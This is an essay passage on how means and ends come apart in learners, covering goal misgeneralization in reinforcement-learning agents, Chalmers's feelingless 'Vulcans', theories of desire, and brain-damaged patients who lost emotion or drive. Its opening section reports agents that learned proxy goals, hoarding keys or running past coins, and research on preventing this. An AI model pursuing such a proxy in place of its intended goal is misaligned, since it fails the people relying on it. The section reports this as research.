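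In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed what can happen when circumstances change after a program has learned where reward usually comes from. They built a maze game based on a suggestion Matthew Barnett made in 2019. The program picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while carrying a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

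The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. If a maze had three keys and six chests, and each chest brought a reward of 1, every key would be worth 1 because there would always be another chest to open. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, only three keys would be worth 1 each, and the rest would be worth nothing.

The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already carried, which were displayed in the top right-hand corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this because keys were easier to get than opened chests and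 were correlated with reward throughout training.

The rat's food lost its value while the lever kept its connection with food. In the maze, the chests were as valuable as before, but the extra keys had nothing to open. The program also could not correct itself, because it had never met such mazes in training and did not learn during the test. But the keys and chests were on the screen, so a program that worked out what each key would lead to could have left the extra ones alone.

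These programs have two parts. The "critic" learns to estimate the value of each state, and the "actor" chooses the moves. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, but after training the actor chooses without using them. A companion experiment suggests that it is too simple to say the program was reading off a high stored value for keys, as a habitual rat might with its lever.

In the companion experiment the program played CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers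 then let the program pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through and continued right all 114 times it got there. The program's behaviour therefore followed neither the reward for coins nor the critic's value estimates.

The experiments are several years old and used small networks that each learned a single game. Later work has mostly been about preventing the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that it became much rarer in CoinRun if just 2 per cent of the training levels had a coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level would go to a coin wherever it was placed.

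*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests game to compare two goals, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals call for nearly the same behaviour. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the behaviour differs because a program rewarded for keys will make long detours to collect them all. The remedy in the title is to focus training on the situations where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. For a program that hoards keys, those would include mazes with more keys than it needs.

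Dickinson made a similar point about rats. A rat that always presses a lever at the same rate never sees what happens when it doesn't press. Likewise, a program that never encounters a useless key can't learn from its training that keys matter only because they open chests. In both cases, the training gives the learner no chance to distinguish the means from the end.

### Valuing, or what valuing left behind

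The miser showed that he wanted money, rather than just following a routine, by taking his coins to the bank when it offered interest. A similar test would work for a rat. If a well-trained rat had come to want lever pressing for its own sake, it should make some effort to reach the lever even when it no longer wanted the food. It might learn to climb a barrier or open a door, for instance. If pressing were only a habit, the rat would press when the lever was in front of it but make no effort to reach it otherwise. The usual devaluation experiment can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because the experimenter puts the rat next to the lever. But the results of some experiments look more like habit than a desire for the action itself, because the animals performed the first action in a sequence and then left out the second, which would have got them food they no longer wanted.

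Whether the routine involves any valuing depends on what a habit is, and psychologists disagree about this. On the older view, a habit is a link between a situation and a response. Seeing the lever triggers the press, and the rat places no value on pressing. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* similarly holds that animals perform goal-directed actions with the goal in memory, and habits without it. If this is right, the habitual rat is not an example of valuing, and neither is a man who flicks a light switch out of habit during a power cut.

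If a habit is a stored value, the case for calling it valuing is stronger. A rat with a stored value of 0.99 for one lever and 0.50 for another would choose the first, so the stored value acts partly as a preference. But it is a prediction of reward, and it falls when the reward fails to come. A chess program's score for being a queen up is similar, because further search can correct it. The rat would therefore have an outdated instrumental value, not a terminal one. Researchers also dispute whether habits by their nature ignore an outcome's worth. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, set out the alternative that this depends on the system controlling the habits. An animal might then have a habit and still be able to hold it back when the outcome no longer appeals.

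The program is harder to classify because it did more than repeat a movement. It found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen, much as the miser was flexible in dealing with his bank. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal measure of this, which compares how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable the path is if it is following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. In a simple grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location scored 0.9999 for goal pursuit, and a mostly aimless one scored 0.07. They did not apply the measure to the key collector, but it would probably score high.

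If we accept that standard, the program was pursuing keys as an end. It had not kept a means while dropping the end, because the keys it collected were no longer a means to anything in its behaviour. However, the program also tried to reach keys already in its inventory, which something that wanted to have keys would have no reason to do. It may instead have been moving towards anything that looked like a key, in which case we need not call anything it pursued a value.

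The rat and the program show that behaviour can continue after it stops serving a purpose, but not that it can begin without one. The regress argument never ruled out the first for agents that don't reason afresh about consequences. If the lever had never produced anything the rat wanted, every reward in the update would be 0, and V would still be 0 after a thousand presses. Some psychologists have held that repetition alone can strengthen a habit. If so, a rat might end up pressing a lever that had never done it any good, but something would still have to get it to press the lever a few hundred times first.

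## A conscious being with no feelings

A rat learns to press a lever because pressing it brings food the rat likes. Some philosophers have imagined beings that never like or dislike anything and asked whether they could have goals. If Hume was right that reason supplies no motive, nothing would move such a being to act.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls a conscious being with no feelings a philosophical Vulcan, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. She consciously experiences seeing, thinking and acting, but she never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. The Vulcans on television differ from her because they can presumably feel pain and have bouts of wild emotion every few years. Chalmers thinks she could still have projects, such as advancing science or helping the people around her. She judges these projects important, and that judgment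 may move her to pursue them.

Someone imagining a Vulcan scientist can easily leave in some feeling by accident. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Declan Smithies adapts an example about an injured motorcyclist who has taken so much anaesthetic that he has no sensations, but is pleased to have survived. The scientist could not be pleased even in this way when an experiment worked. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Joshua Shepherd points out that human thinking is also full of feelings such as curiosity and a sense of effort, and she would lack those too.

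One objection is that a being with no feelings could not be conscious, because every conscious state involves some affect. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that if feelings range from positive to negative, there is presumably a neutral point between them. He knows of no human who is conscious but has no feelings. He thinks conscious animals probably all have feelings, but conscious machines might not.

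Kant doubted that a conscious being with no feelings would do anything. In his lectures on metaphysics, he imagined rational beings who had lost the faculty of pleasure and displeasure, and concluded that, however much they knew, they "would cognize all objects without being moved by them". Galen Strawson (1994) imagined the Aldebaranians, who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. Unlike Kant's beings, they act, because they have inner states that combine with their information to produce what looks like goal-directed movement. Strawson asked whether those states are desires. Peter Carruthers (1999) imagined Phenumb, who can feel pain but feels nothing in connection with desires, and argued that Phenumb still matters morally.

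Someone who asks whether a goal would be meaningful to a Vulcan may be asking whether it would move her, whether she would have a reason to pursue it, or whether her own life would go better if she achieved it. The answers can differ even for ordinary people. A patient may have a reason to take his pills but not be moved to take them. A woman may have a good reason to send money to flood victims and be moved to send it, though her own life goes no better when it arrives.

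### Being moved

Suppose a Vulcan biologist judges that a malaria vaccine would be worth 10 and a better treatment 6, and that she has a 0.3 chance of producing the vaccine and a 0.4 chance of producing the treatment. Multiplying value by probability gives 3 for the vaccine and 2.4 for the treatment, so she chooses the vaccine and orders mosquitoes for the research. If she learns that the vaccine cannot work, she cancels the order. Her wants form the same chains of means and ends as anyone else's, and her interest in mosquitoes passes the dependence test for instrumental value. Her calculation doesn't refer to any feeling. But a calculation alone doesn't move anyone to act, and Kant's beings might do it correctly and still do nothing.

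Chalmers argues that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure. These examples are weak because most mundane acts are means. A man who takes out the bins without enjoying it may do so to stop the kitchen smelling, and he does have feelings about the smell. A better example would be an act whose end also stirred no feeling in him. The evidence that separate brain systems handle motivation and pleasure supports Chalmers better. However, in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book on how people explain their actions, Carruthers writes that pleasure and displeasure play a role in nearly all decision making. He also holds that desires involving affect are quite distinct from goals. If he is right on both points, a Vulcan could still have goals, but she would have to make decisions in a way that people seldom do.

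Smithies, Chalmers's main opponent on most of this, does not side with Kant. He accepts that Vulcans could be motivated to build families, make money or advance science, but denies that they would *want* to do any of these things.

### What it takes to want something

Many philosophers would find this puzzling, because they hold a motivational theory of desire. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The biologist is disposed to act in ways that would produce a vaccine if she is right about how vaccines work, so on this theory she wants one.

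Strawson rejected the theory that wanting something is a tendency to act to bring it about. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground that are deeply interested in the local weather but have no ability or even disposition to act. If it makes sense to say that they want the sun to come out, the theory is false. Strawson instead connected desire with being pleased if the thing comes about and unhappy if it does not. He thought that a creature incapable of any affect could have no genuine conscious desires, so on his view the Aldebaranians, who have no feelings, pursue things without consciously wanting them.

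Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, uses the example of Charlotte to amend this view. Charlotte wants to watch a game of bossaball, an obscure sport, but the idea appeals to her only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. So she wants to watch the game without being disposed to feel pleased when she believes she will. Smithies proposes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it or displeasure when one imagines not having it. The pleasure must be in the thing imagined. If imagining rain gave you pleasant sensations in your toes, you would not thereby want it to rain.

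One of his arguments concerns how people know what they want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you can imagine having one and notice how the thought feels. If wanting were a tendency to act, he thinks, you would have to infer your desires from evidence, much as you infer other people's. This is a fair point about wine, but it is weaker for the biologist, who could find out what she wants by asking herself what is worth doing.

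The theory also has the odd consequence that an agent could pursue a means without wanting it. Bob's car has broken down, and he will have to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. He finds nothing pleasant about the walk, so he seems to be a counterexample to the theory. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to be making progress towards the beer, in which case he wants the walk as a means. If not, he walks without wanting to walk, because he wants beer and believes he has no other way to get it. Bob does still want the beer, whereas the biologist, on this theory, walks to her laboratory wanting neither the walk nor the vaccine.

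Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of desire, following Melinda Vadas (1984). A person may want a good dinner because she will enjoy it, and want to advance science because she judges it important. Vulcans have only desires of the second kind, which Chalmers suggests we might call "Kantian". The label is awkward given what Kant said about beings without pleasure, and Chalmers admits that it probably does not fit Kant's views. Smithies accepts that judgments can make people act. He describes someone who does his duty without taking pleasure in the thought of it, and who might say that he has no desire to do it but must do it anyway.

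Much of this looks like a dispute about the word "desire". Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, distinguishes two senses of it. A person has a *behavioural* desire for whatever he is motivated to bring about, for any reason or none. He has an *attitudinal* desire only if the prospect appeals to him. When, to reduce the deficit, President George H. W. Bush agreed to some demands from the Democratic leadership, he explained that he "didn't want to" but felt he had to. He had a behavioural desire to make the deal but no attitudinal one. The biologist's desire for a vaccine is behavioural. This distinction leaves open whether a behavioural desire gives her a reason to do anything, and whether fulfilling it does her any good.

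### Having a reason

Warren Quinn described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. Radioman, as later writers call him, doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave the man even a slight reason to turn on a radio. Smithies thinks Radioman has no reason because he takes no pleasure in the thought of radios being on. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, had already argued that desires give us reasons only insofar as they dispose us to have feelings such as attraction and aversion. Since a Vulcan has no such feelings, Smithies puts her in the same position as Radioman.

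Chalmers is inclined to think that Radioman does want to turn on radios, and that this gives him some reason to do it, though not an especially good one. Even so, the biologist differs from Radioman, because she can say that fewer children will die if someone asks her what the point is, and he has no answer. Quinn thought that a person in Radioman's position needs the thought that what he is doing leads to something good, and the biologist has that thought about her work.

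Smithies replies that such thoughts are not necessary, since animals and small children act reasonably on their desires without judging anything to be good. Huckleberry Finn acts well when he helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Such thoughts are not sufficient either, because a belief that something is worth doing cannot justify acting if nothing supports it, and if something does, the belief only passes on a justification that began elsewhere. Smithies thinks that taking pleasure in something for no further reason can begin the justification and so stop the regress. This applies the regress argument to reasons instead of wants, and his conclusion is close to Hume's.

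Chalmers answers that the same reasoning would apply to mathematics, where nobody supposes that a feeling must justify our beliefs. Perhaps some beliefs about numbers need no support from others, or rest on intuition, or support one another, and the same could be true of beliefs about value. This seems a good answer. Also, even if the biologist's belief only passes on a justification, she still has that justification. Malaria causes a great deal of suffering, which counts in favour of a vaccine whatever she feels about it. Smithies's view is compatible with this, because he allows that morality may give people reasons that don't match their desires.

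His argument is more persuasive about goals that matter only because the agent is interested in them. A woman who loves collecting bottle tops has a reason to go to a bottle-top fair, even if she doesn't think her collection makes the world better. A Vulcan with the same hobby could not say that she liked bottle tops. Unless she had grounds for thinking that they mattered, she would look a lot like Radioman. So a being without feelings may have plenty of reasons to act, but perhaps none to do things just for fun.

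### Doing her any good

If the vaccine works, the children benefit, but it is less clear whether the biologist does. Smithies thinks not. He relies on Peter Railton's resonance constraint, which holds that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Smithies takes this to require attitudes that give her reasons, and he has argued that only attitudes involving pleasure do so. David DeGrazia reaches a similar conclusion about angels that have no feelings and aim to do what is right. He thinks they have nothing at stake if they don't care emotionally whether they succeed.

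Chalmers is inclined to reject the constraint. He thinks a conscious being's life could go better through knowledge, friendship or the satisfaction of its desires, and not only through pleasure. It is also unclear whether the biologist violates the constraint, because she may find her work compelling in the sense that she judges it worth a lifetime's effort.

Chalmers's main evidence is his moral judgments about Vulcans themselves. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. Smithies says it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for one's own convenience, though a rainforest has no welfare and matters only because it affects beings that have welfare. Chalmers answers that even if we suppose the Vulcan's death affects no one else, killing the Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human being.

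Even if Chalmers is right about this, he may not have shown that success is good for the Vulcan. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post prompted by one of his talks, treats these as separate questions. The blogger is inclined to think that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her in itself. But that lack might be bad for her compared with the life she could have had, in which case we would have strong moral reasons to give her feelings if we could.

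Mogensen thinks that fulfilling a desire makes someone better off only if the desire is attitudinal. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because taking it would be rude. You do what you are most motivated to do, but you still make a sacrifice, and fulfilling your desire to be polite does not make up for missing the pizza. By this standard, fulfilling the biologist's desire for a vaccine does not make her better off.

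Mogensen, however, thinks affect need not be felt. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Some critics suspect that the participants had feelings too slight or brief to report. If affect can be unconscious, a being that never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant could still benefit from having her desires fulfilled. Mogensen is comfortable denying that a Vulcan with no affect, felt or unfelt, would benefit in this way. He adds that other things might still be good for her, or that she might be owed respect even if nothing could benefit or harm her.

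### People who feel very little

Chalmers also argues from the case of people whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. If they matter about as much as the rest of us, it is hard to see how the small step from tiny feelings to none could make an enormous difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range would matter less than excitable people, which Chalmers calls a monstrous view.

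Smithies warns against imagining a Vulcan as a person with faint feelings, and his theory of desire suggests why the step from faint feelings to none might matter more than any earlier reduction. He holds that the strength of a desire matches the pleasure one is disposed to feel in imagining its object. Suppose the thought of her research gives a woman 8 units of pleasure and the thought of an evening's television gives her 2. If all her feelings shrink to a hundredth of their size, the figures become 0.08 and 0.02, and she still wants the research four times as much. The ratio stays the same however far her feelings shrink, until they vanish. Then both figures are 0, and she has no preference. A very small loss of feeling could therefore leave her without any order of priorities.

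This reply works only if what matters is how a person's wants compare with each other. A hedonist who measures how well a life goes by adding up its pleasure would still have to say the woman has almost nothing left to lose. And if Chalmers is right that judgments can rank goals, she could still have priorities after losing her feelings.

Andrew Lee imagined a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness, and judged that its experience has no value. Shepherd agrees, and asks how adding more neutral experiences to such a life could ever produce one that matters. Chalmers has to answer this question. He says he is unsure about very simple creatures, but reasonably confident that conscious thought is enough for a being to matter. Shepherd finds both DeGrazia's judgment and Chalmers's somewhat compelling. He is tempted by the idea that Vulcans matter because they know what is valuable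 and plan accordingly. An unconscious being might do that too, so he doubts that consciousness is what makes Vulcans matter. He also thinks that such a being could deserve the chance to carry out its plans even if it had no welfare. The biologist's project might then deserve our consideration without being good for her.

### The hedonist and the sculptor

An older kind of hedonist would say that feelings are the only things anyone values terminally, so a being without them has no ends, and whatever it pursues serves no end. This bold claim resembles some modest ones. Chris Heathwood notes that people often desire pleasure, and that when they desire something else, it is often because they think it will bring them pleasure. He writes that many of the bolder claims about pleasure and desire come from removing words like "often".

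*What are Emotions?*, an essay on an online forum, describes asking people what they ultimately want. They name something like money or status and, when asked why, say it would make them feel happy or accomplished. When the author then asks whether they just want the feeling, they say no and give up in annoyance. The author wants to make kinetic sculptures, but not for approval or a sense of accomplishment. The author does think feelings are a special sort of end, since everyone values happiness without having to learn to, whereas something has to shape a person into wanting sculptures. But it doesn't follow that happiness is the only thing anyone values for itself.

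Suppose the sculptor gives a finished sculpture a value of 10 and the joy of finishing it a value of 4. A hedonist would say that only the value of the joy is real.

| Outcome | Values both | Values only the joy |
|---|---|---|
| A sculpture, and joy in it | 14 | 4 |
| A sculpture, but no joy | 10 | 0 |
| The same joy from a drug, but no sculpture | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

One reader of the essay proposed an imaginary operation that would leave people unable to feel happy about something, even if they knew it had happened. He thought most people would refuse it. They might refuse only because they feared losing their motivation, so he added that the surgeon would also give them an urge to do the thing. He thought they would still refuse, and concluded that people want both the feeling and the thing it is about.

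Refusing the operation doesn't by itself show that someone values both the sculpture and the joy. The operation lowers the outcome from 14 to 10 for someone who values both, but it also lowers it from 4 to 0 for someone who values only the joy, so either would refuse. The reader also relied on a more familiar observation, that people don't want happy thoughts about something that never happens. In the table, someone who values both loses 10 by choosing the drug over the sculpture, while someone who values only the joy loses nothing. The mother who refused a pill and jumped in front of the truck made the same sort of choice as someone who refuses the drug. A person who would refuse both the operation and the drug probably values both the sculpture and the joy, although the reader was guessing about what people would do.

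People may also dislike the implanted urge itself, because it would make them rather like Radioman. An operation that instead left the sculptor firmly judging that sculptures are worth making would produce someone closer to a Vulcan. This might be less alarming, but it would suit a malaria researcher better than a sculptor, who may never have thought the world needed more sculptures.

A more revealing operation would remove the joy and put nothing in its place. If the sculptor kept working, with no other feeling to gain from it, the hedonist would be wrong about the sculptor. But stopping would not show that the hedonist was right, because Smithies would also expect the desire to disappear. He thinks that wanting something consists in being disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it, but he denies that pleasure is always what people want. Parents who enjoy the thought of their children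 doing well can still look after them for the children's sake. Similarly, someone who goes blind may give up painting even though she did not paint in order to use her eyes.

Another reader of the essay treated emotions as evidence of what a person values. If you are happy after doing something, it probably involved something you wanted. On this account the sculptor's joy is a response to success, and somebody who didn't care whether the sculpture moved would feel little when it did. The hedonist assumes that joy was the aim and the sculpture was a means to it. People do take hot baths for the pleasure. But if joy was only the sculptor's response to the finished work, the aim remains when the joy is removed. Removing feelings would make every other goal pointless only if those goals had been means to feelings, which is what the hedonist set out to prove.

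## Patients who lost emotion or drive

The operations on the sculptor were imaginary, but tumours and strokes sometimes damage a person's feelings, or the drive to act on them, and leave the intellect largely intact. The best-known patient is a man whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985 under the initials EVR. Damasio later called him Elliot. Loring and Meador retell his history in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006).

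EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes. Removing it left damage to the underside and lower inner surface of the lobes, an area called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He went back to work, then quit to start a building business with a man his employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and his second marriage also ended in divorce. Yet two years after surgery his verbal IQ was 120, and he scored 140 on a memory scale with an average of 100. One evaluation concluded that his problems were psychological and treatable with therapy.

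In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR's social reasoning. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward situations, foresee the consequences of actions and work out the steps to a goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later recalled that EVR once produced a long list of sensible options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do. Outside the laboratory, EVR could not buy a small item without a long comparison of brands, prices and ways of buying it, and he spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair.

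EVR had kept his knowledge of means, and he still had plenty of ends. He hoped to marry a minor socialite and persuade her to back a business driving rich people round the country in a motor home. He also refused to part with six broken fans and a collection of dead houseplants. He seems to have had goals but lacked a stable order of priorities, or the ability to use it when he had to choose.

His skill at listing options is not typical of such patients either. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe later studies in which patients with similar damage thought of fewer workable solutions than healthy people to problems such as finding a flat or facing a restaurant bill they couldn't pay.

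### Gut feelings and the gambling task

Damasio explained cases like EVR's with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with sweating or a lurch of the stomach, and the brain links that reaction to that kind of situation. When the person later considers a similar action, the reaction returns and marks the option as bad. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey article, compares these markers to gut feelings and says that the brain often recreates the feeling without involving the body, through an "as-if body loop".

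Markers could save a planner a lot of work. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion possible plans. If gut feeling ruled out eight of the options at every step, only 1,024 plans would remain. Without markers, EVR would have had to reason about options that other people never consider. A marker resembles a stored value, since past experience attaches it to an option. Losing markers could therefore make a person choose means badly even if he cared about the same ends as before.

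Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to study this problem. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a player starts with $2,000 and makes 100 choices from four decks of cards. Every card brings a gain, but some also bring a loss. The payoffs below follow *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

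| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who chose only from A and B would finish $500 in debt, while one who chose only from C and D would finish with $4,500. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues also found that healthy players began to sweat slightly, raising the electrical conductance of their skin, before they chose from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks, even though three of the six could say which decks were bad.

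Bechara's team claimed that healthy players' bodies responded to the bad decks before the players knew which ones they were. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this. Bechara's team had asked players broad questions about the game, but Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck. They found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. If so, their success can be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. The two teams exchanged replies in 2005.

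Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and asked players what they knew after every ten cards. They found that learning followed knowledge. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that partial knowledge in that study typically appeared around the twentieth card, and that skin conductance before a choice did not distinguish good decks from bad at any stage. Its own experiment, which used changing odds, also failed to support the hypothesis.

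People with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that carry many of the body's emotional reactions, do as well as healthy people on the gambling task. Damasio could reply that their brains use the as-if loop. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a missing bodily reaction would no longer count against it.

Another possible explanation for the patients' losses is that they had difficulty correcting a value they had already learned. The first eight cards of deck B bring $800 without a loss, so the bad decks look better at first, and a player has to learn to prefer them and then reverse that preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the large losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then chose as well as healthy people. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2017 experiment that also supports this explanation.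 Patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of, much as the overtrained rats kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

The gambling task has held up better than the original explanation of it. A study of 344 people linked poor performance most strongly to ventromedial damage, although damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also impair performance. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, write that the task has been a standard clinical assessment since 2007. It can show that someone chooses badly without showing that a missing gut feeling is the cause.

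### How much feeling the patients had left

Every patient in these studies had some affect, so none was like Chalmers's Vulcan. People with ventromedial damage often feel less guilt and empathy but more anger and frustration. Among Vietnam veterans with head wounds, those with damage in this area were less likely to be depressed. They reported much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness than others, but as much fatigue and disturbed sleep. Yet in another study, patients with ventromedial damage responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and their general mood was worse than other people's.

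Some of the conflict between these findings may come from differences in the injuries. In a 2004 experiment, patients felt little regret when they learned that a gamble they had rejected would have paid more. A study ten years later found normal regret after ventromedial damage but reduced regret after damage further to the side. Some patients in the earlier experiment had damage in both areas. The causes of damage also differ. A slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to adapt, while a blow to the head usually harms tissue well beyond the area being studied.

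The groups are small too. The studies whose brain maps Schneider and Koenigs reproduce each had five to ten such patients. For *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* (2016), Manohar and Husain had to search a database of 453 people with brain haemorrhages to find 19 with suitably confined damage. They said that evidence from such patients was scant and that its results on motivation and affect conflicted.

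Patients with ventromedial damage are less consistent than healthy people in simple preferences, such as those between foods or colours. They may choose X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X. On Smithies's theory of desire, a person's wants should stay in the same order if all her feelings weaken in proportion. If that is right, either the patients' feelings did not weaken in proportion, or the damage affected something besides feeling.

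Bechara and Damasio suggested in 2005 that the damage affects feelings about possible future events more than feelings about present ones. If so, EVR might have been upset when he lost his savings but unmoved beforehand by the thought of losing them. He would then have cared about the outcome only when it was too late to choose a better means.

### Squeezing for money

In other patients, the prospect of a reward still produces a bodily response but no longer produces effort. The damage is in the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start and select actions. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes people who do and think very little of their own accord. They typically say their minds feel empty when nothing is stimulating them, but they can respond normally when someone prompts them.

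In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 such patients with 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, which is often accompanied by apathy. Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers measured skin conductance to gauge their emotional response to the money.

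The two groups responded similarly to instructions, so the patients with basal ganglia damage were able to vary their grip. Their skin responses to the money were also similar. But unlike the people with Parkinson's disease, the patients with basal ganglia damage did not adjust their grip to the sum on offer. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) had found in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they cannot report how much money is at stake.

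A simple formula shows why the skin measurement matters:

force = b + k × s × m

Here m is the sum of money, s is how strongly the person responds to each unit of it, k is how much of that response turns into effort, and b is the force the person uses regardless of the sum. Suppose b is 20, and k and s are both 1. The person squeezes with a force of 30 for a sum of 10, and 60 for a sum of 40. If either k or s falls to 0, the force is 20 for both sums. Grip force alone therefore can't show whether someone has stopped responding to the money or still responds but no longer turns that response into effort. The patients' skin responses suggest that their s was intact and their k was close to 0.

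The woman who liked books and concerts stopped wanting more money either because the shops had closed or because she had lost interest in everything they sold. Neither explains what happened to these patients. Money could still buy things, they could still get it by squeezing, and their bodies still reacted emotionally to the prospect of it. The experiment therefore comes close to testing whether wealth can stop motivating someone who still understands its worth.

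This evidence falls short because a change in skin conductance doesn't show that a patient understands what money can buy. Better evidence would be a patient who said what he could do with the larger sum and took it when offered either sum for free, but would not squeeze harder to earn it. The study also compares the patients with people who have Parkinson's disease, so it does not show that the patients' skin responses were as strong as a healthy person's.

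Whether such a patient still wants the larger sum more than the smaller one depends on which theory of desire is right. If wanting is a disposition to act, he apparently doesn't, but if it is a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of having something, he may want the larger sum as much as ever.

### A man who couldn't be bothered

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who lost his drive after strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain. He had been outgoing, but became withdrawn and lost his job, then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He spent most days at home, waiting for his flatmates to return and cook. His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed.

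In one test, KD watched a light change from red to amber to green, then had to look at a target as quickly as possible. Looking t milliseconds after the green light earned 150 × e^(−t/100) pence, and looking too soon cost 10p. Waiting for green and looking 250 milliseconds later earned about 12p. Someone who guessed when the light would change could look after 63 milliseconds, as healthy volunteers often did, and earn about 80p. Even if half the guesses were too early, guessing would earn about 35p on average. The volunteers responded early on 42 per cent of trials, and KD on 8 per cent.

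A second test had no fines, which KD might simply have been avoiding in the first. It rewarded quick looks to one side but not the other. Healthy people looked 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, while KD showed almost no difference. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, he was 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. The difference was no longer statistically significant after four weeks without medication, but it returned when he took ropinirole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he also talked more freely, took more interest in events around him and found a job.

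KD's problem returned when he stopped the medication, so practice probably doesn't explain his improvement. But he was only one patient, and he had no placebo phase. The study also doesn't settle whether he had lost his ends. KD had loved music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". If he would have enjoyed the music had a flatmate set up the system, then he still valued the end to some degree, but it no longer moved him to take the means. If he wouldn't have enjoyed it, he had lost the end too.

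### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, one of the researchers who gave lemon-lime drinks to thirsty people, has spent much of his career separating these two possibilities in animals. He calls the pleasure in a reward "liking" and the motivation to pursue it "wanting". He judges liking from an animal's face, since rats and human babies both lick their lips when they taste something sweet.

In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, so they liked the sugar without wanting it. Two years later, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein passed an electric current through a region of rats' brains, which made the rats eat eagerly. The current did not make the rats show more pleasure in the taste, so it increased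 wanting without increasing liking.

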